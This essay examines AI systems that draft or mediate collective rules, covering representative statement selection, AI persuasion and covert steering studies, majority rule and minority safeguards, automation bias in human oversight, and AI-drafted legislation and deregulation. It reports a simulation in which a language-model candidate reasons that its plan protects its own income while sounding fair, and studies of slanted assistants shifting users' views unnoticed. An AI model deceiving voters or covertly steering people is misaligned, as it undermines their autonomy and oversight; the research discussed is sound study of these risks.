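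Suppose the cooperative wants five statements about how to share its return, and households can rate any statement from 1 to 5. Each statement on the list will stand for 60 households. The guarantee is that no 60 households can complain, "There is a statement we would all rate at least 4, but each of us got one we rate below 4." The guarantee also holds for any other rating in place of 4, and it covers every statement anyone could write, not just those already proposed.

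The method finds the statement with the highest 60th-best rating, which means the one that can please 60 households most. It assigns that statement to the 60 households that like it best, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 240.

If 60 households did have such a complaint, all 60 would still have been waiting when the method assigned a statement to the first of them. The statement they wanted would therefore have been available, and at least 60 households would have rated it 4 or more. The method always picks the statement with the highest 60th-best rating, so all 60 households that received the chosen statement must have rated it at least 4. The first of the complaining households was among them, so it could not have had that complaint.

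The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since a group of 60 households has no valid complaint if even one of them is content. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger version, under which no group of 60 could all do better with some other statement, is sometimes impossible.

It also assumes that a language model can perfectly predict how any household would rate any statement, and can always find the best possible statement for a given set of households. No model can do either. In a trial, Fish and colleagues collected 100 Americans' views on abortion policy and had GPT-4o distil them into five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

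Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, proved a version of the guarantee that still holds when the model makes errors, but the larger the errors, the bigger or more dissatisfied a group must be before the guarantee protects it. Their method also limits the total length of the list, so that a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the words. It beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on opinions about improving a city. But the method runs without a measure of how large its errors are, so unless the developer checks the predictions against real ratings, members know that they have some guarantee but not how strong it is.

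Another successor, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), returns to seeking a single statement, this time from the "proportional veto core". This is the set of statements that no group can block when each group's blocking power is proportional to its size. Thirty percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer every statement in some set containing more than 70 percent of all possible statements. With high probability, the method finds a statement that is approximately in the core by sampling voters and alternatives.

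A representative list may be more useful than a consensus for a system that designs rules. The cooperative could ask for five rules instead of five statements and put them all on the ballot. That would make it harder for a developer to leave out a rule that a like-minded fifth of the members wanted, though the developer would still supply the predictions.

### From helping to steering

A system that helps people work out what they want is well placed to influence what they conclude. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted both what its users wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

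People also tend to leave such assistants' writing unchanged. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their political opinion. They changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and usually not by much. Readers judged the writers' opinions to be more extreme when they read the AI-assisted paragraphs than when they read the same people's own writing, and most writers had said they didn't want this. Warning a new set of writers made no reliable difference. If the cooperative's members used such a tool to write their opinions, a mediator would be looking for common ground among positions that the tool had already altered.

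A facilitator can even change how a group divides its money without anyone noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide donations among charities. Across two studies with 879 people, AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that went to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it felt more inclusive, although they took part no more equally than before. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator shifted the donations. The cooperative therefore can't assume that a mediator is unbiased because members are satisfied with it.

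### How far AI can move opinion on policy

Systems instructed to persuade people, as none of those facilitators were, have much larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot told to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The strongest model moved people's agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, and in a follow-up with an earlier version of that model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. Filling it with facts worked better, but the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

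Two American studies measured the effect on the share of people who took the side being argued for. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign adverts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open persuasion with a hidden kind:

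| Policy | Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants | AI conversation | 20 |
| | Campaign advert | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | AI conversation | 14 |
| | Campaign advert (from an earlier study, adjusted) | 6 |
| Basic income of $1,500 a month | One openly persuasive AI conversation | 21 |
| | Eight weeks of hidden AI persuasion | 1 |

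The last figure is the most reassuring in this literature. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant, which for some of them argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of these users never saw it mentioned. A 1-point change could also easily be due to chance, although a more sensitive measure of attitudes did detect a small effect.

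The reassurance doesn't extend to deliberation, where everybody has come to discuss the rule. In a side experiment from the same study that is closer to that case, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a balanced account or a favourable one without disclosing the slant. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the openly persuasive conversation about basic income and 0.03 for the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Three weeks later the shift was still 0.10. A mediator with a slight slant could plausibly have an effect of this size on every member who used it.

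Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, so an opinion survey might not reveal how much an AI system had changed a vote.

### Is a persuaded majority a check?

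A vote is a check on a rule-designing system only if members are likely to reject bad rules. Suppose half of all proposed rules are good, and that members would approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones without hearing from the system. An approved rule is then good 82 percent of the time. If the system argues for its proposals so skilfully that members approve 98 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones, an approved rule is good only 52 percent of the time. Approval is then almost no evidence that a rule is good. A rejection would still be informative, because a rule that failed despite the system's advocacy would probably be bad.

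Most members in this example do want the rule, and the count is accurate. But their approval isn't independent evidence in the system's favour, because the system produced it.

One reply is that human campaigners persuade people too. Every election follows months of advocacy, and few people think this makes the result worthless. As the table shows, an advert lasting less than a minute can move support for a policy by 13.5 points. Some persuasion is also what deliberation is for. A member who stops supporting equal shares after learning that they would leave the fund empty hasn't lost any independence. If AI systems argue better than people do, members may end up better informed.

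This reply is right that persuasion alone doesn't discredit a vote. It also corrects the impression that chatbots have unprecedented persuasive power, since the adverts in Chen and colleagues' study were much shorter than the conversations, and nobody tested a human canvasser who talked for as long. But a campaign usually has an opponent who points out the other side's errors. A single mediator talking privately to 300 households has no such opponent, and no household hears what it tells the others. This matters more if the most persuasive version is also the least accurate. Voters also know that a campaigner wants something, whereas they may think a mediator is neutral. And a campaigner doesn't normally write the proposal, choose the alternatives and predict the votes as well.

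So the comparison with human campaigns holds best when members know who is arguing for what, and when somebody equally capable argues the other side. The cooperative could give a proposal's opponents their own AI system, but the experiments above gave each person only one chatbot arguing one side, so they don't show whether two opposing chatbots would cancel out each other's effects. The cooperative could also wait a month between the discussion and the vote, because much of a conversation's effect may have worn off by then.

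A more direct test would seat half the households, chosen at random, at tables with no AI mediator. With 150 households on each side, a difference of more than about 11 percentage points in support for the rule would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would therefore detect an effect as large as the 21 points for basic income, but not one as small as the 5.5 points that the charity facilitators produced. A large difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because better-informed tables ought to vote differently, but it would give members a reason to read what the mediator had said before they counted the votes from its tables.

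## Protecting the people who are outvoted

Suppose the cooperative's members could add options to the ballot, the mediator was unbiased, and an honest count showed 200 of the 300 households in favour of the new rule. The other 100 have to live under it too. Whether they have a fair complaint depends on why a majority should get its way.

### The argument for majority rule

The usual argument goes like this:

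1. Everyone who will live under a rule has equal standing.
2. People with equal standing should have equal votes.
3. If votes are equal, the larger side should prevail.
4. So the rule that most people prefer should stand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out the philosopher Peter Singer's defence of equal votes. Singer argues that when people insist on different ways of running the life they share, each in effect claims a right to be dictator over it. They can't all have that right, and an equal vote is a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same claim. When there are only two options, May's theorem supports his view that this compromise is fair.

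Majority rule also makes sense for people who don't know which side they will be on. Suppose three members vote on a long series of proposals, and each is as likely to be for a proposal as against it. Under majority rule, each member gets the result they want 75 percent of the time. If any one member can block a change, the figure falls to 62.5 percent, because a single objector can defeat a proposal the other two want. The political scientist Douglas Rae made the general version of this argument in 1969. It assumes that members have no special attachment to the status quo and that nobody is on the losing side more often than anyone else.

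Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that none of the three ideas in his title entails another. If he is right, someone can accept that all 300 households are equals and still deny that the majority of 200 should win. Three cases show where the argument might fail.

### A mild majority

The cooperative votes on whether to pay out its return once a year instead of every month. The change would save 200 households £10 each in bank charges. It would cost the other 100, who live from month to month, £300 each in overdraft interest. The change passes by 200 votes to 100, although it would save the majority £2,000 in total and cost the minority £30,000.

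Rae's argument doesn't help here because it is based on how often people win, regardless of how much each win is worth. The second premise is the weak point. Saunders cites a proposal by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey to give people votes in proportion to their stakes, on the view that treating people as equals can require unequal votes. Votes weighted this way would easily defeat the yearly payment.

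But somebody would have to measure the stakes. Members would exaggerate their own, and a developer who estimated them from financial records would control the result of every vote. Measuring stakes in money would also favour the rich. A household that invests five times as much as its neighbours usually has more money at stake in any rule for sharing the return, so it would get more votes on how far to redistribute.

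One advantage of equal votes is that anyone can check that they are equal. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people have a basic interest in being able to see that others are treating them as equals, and that an equal say is the only way to show this when people disagree about nearly everything else.

It therefore seems better to keep the votes equal and improve the options. The cooperative could pay households yearly by default and monthly on request. A rule-designing system is well suited to finding such compromises, but it will search for them only if its objective includes the size of people's losses as well as the number of votes.

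### A permanent minority

Saunders imagines nine people, five of whom always vote together. The other four each have a vote, but they could stay at home every time without changing any result.

His second example is a society in which three-quarters of the people care only about cost, while a quarter would pay more for trees and clean streets. If four such questions come up, the first group wins all four. Tossing a coin over each question would give the minority two wins on average, but one seems about right for a quarter of the population.

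Lottery voting would produce that on average. Everyone votes, somebody draws one ballot at random, and the group adopts the option marked on it. Each person has the same chance of deciding the outcome, so the votes are equal, but the larger side doesn't always win. Lottery voting is therefore a counterexample to the third premise as a claim about what equality requires. The DeepMind experiments used an equivalent lottery to decide their votes.

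Lottery voting has serious drawbacks. The minority in Saunders' example would still have about a 32 percent chance of losing all four votes. If the cooperative voted every month, a household that always voted to give itself the entire fund would succeed about once every 25 years. Saunders offers the method mainly to show that majority rule needs a defence of its own. He thinks the choice between the two depends on circumstances, such as whether the group has a permanent minority.

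The problem of a permanent minority differs from the tyranny of the majority, in which the larger group uses its votes to exploit or oppress the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well but follow its own idea of good treatment, which the minority never gets to correct. Christiano concludes that the vote then loses authority, at least over the people who always lose. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh also argues that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality, because it overlooks the power a group has through its numbers.

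A single vote on an AI-designed rule can create a permanent minority. In Saunders' example, the minority loses four separate votes and might persuade somebody before the next one. But a household that loses the vote on a sharing rule may get a little less every month for as long as the rule lasts, and have no later vote in which to oppose it.

A system could also let the minority win sometimes, which voters find hard to arrange. Saunders notes that even if everyone in a majority agrees that the minority should sometimes win, they have no way to coordinate who will switch sides and when. A system that chooses projects for a neighbourhood could record which groups have had their way and give more weight to those that haven't.

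### A rule that removes someone's vote

Suppose that 299 households vote to take away the vote of the last one because it objects to everything. The argument implies that this decision should stand, but it can't justify denying that household equal standing, because the household's equal standing is one of its premises.

The household doesn't have to prove that the loss will do it much harm, or that it has often been outvoted before. With the yearly payments, members had to weigh a large harm against the reasons for following the majority. They don't have to do that here, because the decision removes the reason for following the majority at all.

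Elected majorities have used their power against the people they outvoted. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2025) describes how Juan Perón legitimately won Argentina's presidency in 1946, while his party won 109 of the 158 seats in Congress. Congress then impeached three of the five Supreme Court judges and made it a crime to "disrespect" the government. The authorities soon used that law to jail the leader of the opposition.

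A learned rule could have a similar effect without mentioning anyone's vote. Suppose only households that paid into the fund last year may vote, and the rule pays some of them so little that they stop paying in. They then lose their votes, though nobody may have intended it. Members would have to work out which households the rule is likely to drive out, and they can't learn that from reading the rule.

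The argument for majority rule is therefore sound only if everyone keeps their vote, the losing side changes from one decision to the next, and the stakes are roughly similar. Rules for sharing money often fail to meet the last two conditions.

### Two workers who kept electing each other

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a lasting minority emerge in a simulation. Language models play workers, each with a skill level drawn from US income data and a short biography, such as that of a teacher or the founder of a small technology company. The workers choose their hours and, as in the AI Economist, a planner sets their taxes and shares out the revenue equally. In one version, the workers elect a planner by majority every tax year, after each candidate publishes its reasoning and a proposed tax schedule.

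In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other, though nobody had programmed them to form a coalition. Their utility, a score based on income, effort and satisfaction with the taxes, stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. Karten and colleagues print a sample platform in which the candidate reasons that its tax plan will protect its own income "while sounding fair to the median voter".

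All three workers ran on the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The result shows that majority elections can produce a stable coalition against one member in a simulation of this kind, but not how often people would do the same. The model's training data presumably included many human accounts of majorities exploiting minorities, and the model may have been reproducing that pattern.

The 25 percent is also a gap between workers, so it may partly reflect differences in their skill and in how they feel about taxes. Measuring how much the elections harmed the third worker would require simulating the same three workers without elections.

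It is a little surprising that the coalition lasted, since coalitions that divide a fixed sum are easy to break up. Perhaps the third worker's model never proposed a better deal to one of its rivals, or perhaps no tax schedule would have benefited just one of them.

In another run, with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and total welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new tax schedule. This doesn't show that larger electorates protect minorities, because the run also used different tax brackets, and total welfare doesn't measure whether the same workers kept losing.

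A developer could still use such simulations to look for possible problems. If two in three simulated households gang up on the rest under a proposed rule, members should know before they vote. If none do, that is only weak evidence that real households won't.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Training a system on votes makes these worries more pressing. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the simple majority rule in the Democratic AI experiments could disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views. Designers of constitutions have tried many ways to prevent this, and each would enter an AI-designed rule at a different point:

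| Safeguard | How it would enter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | The search discards any rule that crosses a fixed limit | Somebody has to decide what counts as a right |
| Penalty for harm | The objective subtracts points for losses to the worst-off | Enough votes can outweigh any loss |
| Supermajority | A rule needs, say, two-thirds of the votes | Bad rules already in force are harder to replace |
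| Veto | Certain groups must each approve the rule | One group can hold out for a better deal |
| Proportional representation | Each group gets its share of seats, projects or ballot options | Some decisions can't be shared out |

Rights give the firmest protection, but whoever writes the list of rights can also decide how much redistribution there will be, which is the question members were going to vote on. Suppose that in the investment game the rich player has put in 5 of 10 coins, each of the others has put in both of their coins, and the fund has grown to 17.6. Shares by amount is the only one of the three standard rules that satisfies a right to get back at least what you put in. It violates a right to end the round with at least 4 coins, which the other two rules satisfy.

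With both rights on the list, none of the three rules is allowed. A search could still find a division that satisfies both, such as paying the rich player 5.6 coins and the others 4 each. But if the rich player puts in nothing, the fund comes to only 9.6 coins, which is too little to give the other three 4 each. The system can't guarantee a fixed limit when keeping to it depends on contributions the system doesn't control.

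Levitsky and Ziblatt want a short list that protects only individual liberties and the democratic process itself from majorities, and leaves ordinary laws to the majority. They accept that people will always disagree about which liberties belong on the list. As an example of going too far, they cite the US Supreme Court of the early twentieth century, which struck down laws on child labour, working hours and wages. A developer who turns a phrase like "equality before the law" into code has to interpret it as a judge would, probably with less training and fewer people watching. The cooperative would do better to write its own list and have someone independent check the code against it.

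Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the objective. Suppose Rule P would win 75 percent of the votes and make the worst-off household lose 6 coins, while Rule Q would win 60 percent and make that household lose 1 coin. If the objective subtracts 4 points from a rule's vote percentage for each coin lost, P scores 51 and Q scores 56, so the system picks Q. If P's support rose to 85 percent, it would score 61 and the system would pick P, even though the household would still lose 6 coins. A penalty makes the system less likely to pick a harmful rule but doesn't rule it out, and somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

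The people who lose a vote aren't always the worst-off. In the investment game, the natural minority is the rich player, and a penalty for harming the poorest doesn't protect that player. The power to stop contributing did help, and the rule that neglected the rich player failed because that player used it.

Supermajority rules protect people from change, which benefits them only if the status quo treats them well. Suppose a rule already in force is harming 100 of the 300 households. They need 51 allies to replace it by simple majority, but 100 if replacing it takes two-thirds of the votes. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues on these grounds that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. On this view, the voting cycles that arise when people divide a fixed sum are partly helpful,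 since the losers can hope to join the next majority.

McGann's argument is convincing where coalitions shift. It offers much less to a permanent minority, which can't find 51 allies, let alone 100. But a two-thirds requirement is also a poor remedy for that group. Such a minority can block new harms only if it makes up more than a third of the voters, and it can't repeal existing laws that harm it. Levitsky and Ziblatt add that limits on majority rule have often benefited powerful minorities, including slaveholders in the American South. They would keep supermajority requirements for changes to basic rights and procedures, which seems right.

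Vetoes can protect a group of any size. The cooperative, for example, might require the approval of most newcomers as well as most members. But a veto may protect the wrong minority. When Chile returned to democracy, the centre-left won most of the elected seats in the Senate, but nine senators appointed by the outgoing military regime gave the regime's allies a majority. Even a group that deserves protection can abuse a veto, as the player with one does in the single-round game of dividing a dollar. A system trained to get its rules approved would also learn to please the veto holders first, because its rules can't pass without their votes.

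Proportional representation suits things that members can divide among themselves. The participatory budgeting score described earlier rewards proportionality in the choice of public projects, and a list of statements that represents every large group does something similar for opinions. But the cooperative can have only one sharing rule at a time, and a group with four of the nine board seats will still lose every vote to a bloc of five.

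A member with a vote can even have no power at all, and Saunders cites Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community as an example. In 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

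The cooperative would probably do best to protect a short list of rights, including the right to vote, and decide everything else by simple majority, with proportional shares of anything that can be divided. A penalty for harm is also worth adding, as long as everyone understands that it doesn't guarantee protection.

### Getting the losers to accept

Some people will lose even under good safeguards. A democracy can't last long without their willingness to accept the result, which political scientists call "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI tool could increase it.

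The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, one of which was a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half, chosen at random, then explored a chart of other people's views, which placed a figure for each person according to an AI model's prediction of how strongly they supported the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, from low, middling and high supporters, and could listen to recordings of these people talking about their lives and work. Separately, an AI had interviewed about half of all participants beforehand, by voice, for about 45 minutes.

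At the end, every participant learned that the decision had gone against them. These are the effects of seeing the display:

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 |
| Actual support for the policies | 0.10 |

The first two effects are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for an effect on willingness to comply is weaker and falls just short of statistical significance, and the change in support is too small to distinguish from zero. People came to trust the decision more without coming to agree with it, which is what losers' consent means.

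However, the figures in the table are for people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the effect on trust was 0.53 smaller, or only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and took the loss harder. Members of a cooperative voting on their own savings would surely feel invested too.

The participants who didn't see the display got only the result and a brief justification, so almost any extra information might have raised their trust. The experiment can't separate the effect of the recordings from the effect of seeing how opinion was divided.

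Greater trust also doesn't show that the decision was fair. In this experiment, the researchers chose the profiles so that every participant would lose. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that was mostly against it and learned that it had failed, while opponents saw a crowd that was mostly for it and learned that it had passed. No single vote could have produced both results. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but the display increased people's trust in a majority that the researchers had constructed.

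One participant correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but dropped the idea after hearing a genuine recording of their own interview in the display. A developer could mislead real members in the same way, without faking any recordings, by choosing which households' stories to show.

People can also reject a decision that was fair. Another participant admitted that they felt heard only when a proposal went their way. If acceptance depends that much on the result, a developer shouldn't use it to measure fairness, let alone train a system to maximise it.

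The losing households need evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone feels, such as the real count, the burden the rule puts on each group, and a record of how often the same households have lost. Several people Fulay and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. One complained that majority support was "not a reason" for a policy and that nobody had said whether the policy would be good for business. Others wanted to revise the proposals or vote again, which the experiment didn't allow.

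## When human approval is real, before and after adoption

People who can revise a rule or vote on it again have more control than people who can only accept it. Suppose the cooperative's board ratifies a learned rule after a ten-minute presentation by the developer. The board members are all human and vote freely, but they might have approved almost any rule the developer presented.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only under four conditions. They need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues had in mind people who supervise a running system, such as a factory robot. For someone approving a rule, similar conditions can take a form that outsiders can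 check:

| Condition | How to check it | Approval in name only |
|---|---|---|
| The approver understands the rule | Ask which of two invented households it would pay more, ten times over | They have read the developer's summary |
| They have time and alternatives | Divide the hours available by the number of decisions, and count the options | They get a thousand clauses, one draft and a week |
| They can refuse at a bearable cost | Find out what happens the day after a "no" | The fund pays nobody, or the approver loses their job |
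| They answer to the people affected | Find out who can remove them | Only the developer can |
| They can undo the decision | Ask how and by what date the old rule could be back in force | Nobody kept the old rule in working order |

Someone who guesses on the prediction test will get at least nine of the ten pairs right only about 1 percent of the time, so nine is a reasonable pass mark. A board could probably pass if the rule were one line long or a network simple enough to display on a chart, like the one in the Democratic AI paper. If no board member can pass after a month of study, the board is relying on the developer's word.

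Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. One of their examples is a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A board's power to reject a rule is a pseudo-option if the developer can resubmit the same rule every week until it passes.

A panel of outside experts could meet every condition except the fourth. Its approval would be real and might protect the households well, but it wouldn't give them control.

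### Why reviewers wave things through

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes some of the evidence. In aviation research from 1999, people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier practice, so people can also stop following a tool's recommendations, whether or not they are right.

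*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes measuring this bias by counting the cases where someone first gives the right answer and then switches to the machine's wrong one. This is better than counting all the errors people let through, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. The study also reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed. A proper check requires giving reviewers more time, but that may not remove the bias.

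Extra work seems to have a clearer effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide figures taken from company reports. The participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures. Those who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of a person's performance was their attitude to AI, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. A cooperative should therefore be wary of a review panel made up of members who volunteered because they like the technology.

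In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests that they can't do this reliably. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the low-level employees who were supposed to oversee them.

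Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Policymakers have mostly taken a different approach. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on AI in government.

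Sterz and colleagues read the research less pessimistically, citing cases where operators did spot a system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that automation bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This variation suggests that some checks can work, though Green is right that nobody should assume a check does.

His evidence also concerns people who review one decision after another, such as a judge who is given risk scores. A board that approves a rule decides once and can take longer. But a mistake in a rule affects everybody it covers, and the board has no correct answers to check the rule against. Beck and colleagues could say which emissions figures were wrong, but two careful people may disagree about whether a tax is too high.

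The cooperative could still test how well its reviewers catch mistakes that can be verified. Someone independent could plant 20 faulty clauses in a long draft, such as ones that contradict the stated purpose or miscalculate a share, and remove them after the review. If the reviewers caught only four, members should expect them to miss about four-fifths of the real faults of that kind too.

Better AI systems won't necessarily make this easier. Reviewers stay alert when a system makes a mistake in every second draft, but when it makes a mistake in one draft out of 500, they have good reason to trust it and little reason to read the next draft closely.

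### California's proposed limit

For several years, legislators have been open about using AI to write bills. In 2023, New York Assembly member Clyde Vanel used it to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, and Congressman Ro Khanna drafted parts of federal legislation with ChatGPT. In 2024, Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin did the same for part of a bill on political deepfakes. These examples come from NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), which describes an attempt to limit the practice.

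Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law would be invalid if AI turned out to have replaced human decision-making in its creation. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and analysis, such as compiling, comparing and summarising laws, and the amendment wouldn't completely ban its use in drafting.

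The amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both the Assembly and the Senate, then voter approval. Krell told NPR that she chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because an amendment would have to go to the voters. Voters would therefore decide directly on the limit on AI, though they never vote on most of the laws it covers.

Krell didn't explain how to establish that AI had replaced human judgment. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that a law against using AI has to be precise about who can't use what. That precision is difficult. Suppose one legislator asks a chatbot for a bill on rental deposits, reads it carefully, lowers the maximum deposit from two months' rent to one, and introduces it. Another asks a chatbot which of five housing policies to adopt, accepts the answer, and writes every word of the bill herself. A test that counted AI-written words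 would void the first legislator's law and not the second's, even though only the first legislator made the choice that tenants care about most.

Many legislators don't write their own bills. Staff do much of the drafting, and lobbyists often supply text that lawmakers adopt with few or no changes. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking, but he also worries that legislators who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through.

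The comparison with lobbyists shows that a law isn't illegitimate just because a legislator didn't write it, but it doesn't show that a model is as safe a drafter as a lobbyist. Legislators can usually guess what a lobbyist for landlords wants, but they may not know how a model is biased. Landlords and tenants also send different lobbyists, while hundreds of legislators may use the same model, so the same bias could enter many laws at once. Some products, such as FiscalNote's platform, both help write bills and forecast whether they will pass, which combines two of the ingredients of agenda power.

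The best response is probably to question the legislator who approves a bill instead of examining who or what drafted it. Legislators could be asked what each clause does, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The same questions would expose a legislator who had introduced a lobbyist's bill unread. They would work better in a committee hearing than in court, because if judges could strike down any law whose sponsor failed such a test, few laws would be safe and every legislator would have a reason to hide their use of AI.

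### Supplying knowledge and making the judgment

Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, argues that AI can properly help a legislature acquire, organise, analyse, compare and communicate knowledge, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). He argues that legislative judgment should stay with the institutions that have democratic authority. This judgment includes deciding the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it.

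In the four-player investment game, a system supplies knowledge when it predicts how many coins the players will end with under shares by amount and by fraction. Deciding that a smaller gap between rich and poor is worth a lower total is a judgment. On this view, a developer who gives a system an objective has made part of the judgment before the system produces a draft.

The distinction between organising knowledge and making decisions is less clear in intermediate cases. A system that condenses 10,000 public comments into five arguments organises knowledge, but it also determines which arguments officials don't see. Officials can limit this by reading a random sample of the comments and checking for arguments missing from the summary.

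Zamboni also argues that legislation shapes the future, while AI depends on knowledge of the past. This seems the weaker reason, because human legislators learn from the past too, and an AI search can find rules that nobody has tried. Responsibility is a better reason, because voters can remove a legislator who strikes a bad balance but can't vote out a model.

### AI in US rulemaking

Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules that Americans live under. Congress passes a statute, and an agency fills in the details through regulations. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to give a reasoned explanation for its decision.

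AI is now used in nearly every step of rulemaking, and the Department of Transportation has gone furthest in using it for drafting. ProPublica reports that at a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. "We don't even need a very good rule," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, and said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes.

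Staff would do the rest, which one of them understood to mean proofreading. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. That kind of omission is easy to spot, but the department had fewer people to catch subtler ones. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. By January 2026 it had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

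Other agencies use AI to find rules to abolish. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led, planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and eliminate half of them, according to Thubron in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. DOGE offered a similar tool, SweetREX, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, whose rules cover areas including sex discrimination in mortgage assistance.

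FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports on the instructions and slides that DOGE gave HUD staff. Those documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), show how the approval was supposed to work. The tool goes through the regulations section by section and recommends keeping or deleting all or part of each. Staff record their response in a spreadsheet, lawyers review it, and the software drafts the legal documents.

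DOGE told staff that they were "in full control of which regulations stay or go". Formally they were, but the instructions also call the proposed deletions "the default case" and make some answers more work than others:

| The tool recommends | The reviewer wants to | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a section | Delete it | None |
| Keeping a section | Delete it | About one sentence |
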